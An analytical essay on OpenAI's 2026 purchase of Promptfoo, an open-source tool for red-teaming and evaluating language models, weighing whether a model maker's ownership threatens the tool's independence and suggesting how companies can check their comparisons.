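Independence matters for open tools because people use them to compare suppliers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, a company of 23 people. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that about 130,000 developers used the tool each month, along with teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. Many of these users test models from OpenAI's competitors, and Promptfoo lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

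OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project while putting Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting many providers and models. Neither announcement gave outsiders any control over which tests the project adds or how it grades them.

OpenAI has kept the promises that are easy to check. By 16 March, Promptfoo had announced on its project page that it had joined OpenAI and that its software would keep the MIT licence. The developers were still releasing new versions in late October, and the software still works with models from many companies.

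OpenAI has also come to depend on the open version. In June, OpenAI (2026) began winding down Evals, its own product for testing models, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. It made Evals read-only and set 30 November as the closing date. Evals users kept their tests on OpenAI's platform, whereas Promptfoo users keep theirs in a file that they can run against any supplier's model. In this respect, the purchase has left some customers less tied to OpenAI.

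Promises about effort and fairness are harder to check. According to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*, D'Angelo wrote that the team would work inside Frontier once the deal closed, and OpenAI now sells its managed red-teaming service alongside the free tool. The free version could gradually fall behind if paying customers got the best new attacks first. That risk existed before the acquisition. Kovacs reports in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* that Promptfoo had already raised more than $23 million, and its investors would have expected it to make money.

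An owner that makes models could also affect the results without anyone intending to cheat. If a new attack worked unusually well on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's staff would have a reason to delay adding it to Promptfoo until they had fixed the problem. This might be responsible disclosure, but they might not do the same for attacks on a competitor's models. Promptfoo also uses an OpenAI model to write attacks by default, and that model may be better at attacking some companies' models than others.

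Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that companies using models from several suppliers will often prefer a tester with no apparent reason to favour any one supplier. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, is describing how it expects buyers to see Promptfoo and doesn't show that the tool's results have changed.

Garak and PyRIT have the same conflict of interest as Promptfoo, because NVIDIA and Microsoft, which maintain them, both have large AI businesses. Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic gave Petri to a non-profit so that outsiders would trust the tool's results more. OpenAI could do the same with the open version of Promptfoo and still use the code in Frontier.

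The MIT licence gives users some protection in the meantime, because OpenAI can't withdraw the versions it has already published and anyone can start a separate project from them. But that project would soon be out of date unless people added new attacks and kept up with changes to the models. As a simpler precaution, a company comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's can have models from at least two suppliers write the attacks, read a sample of the grader's verdicts, and repeat the comparison with a tool that OpenAI doesn't own.
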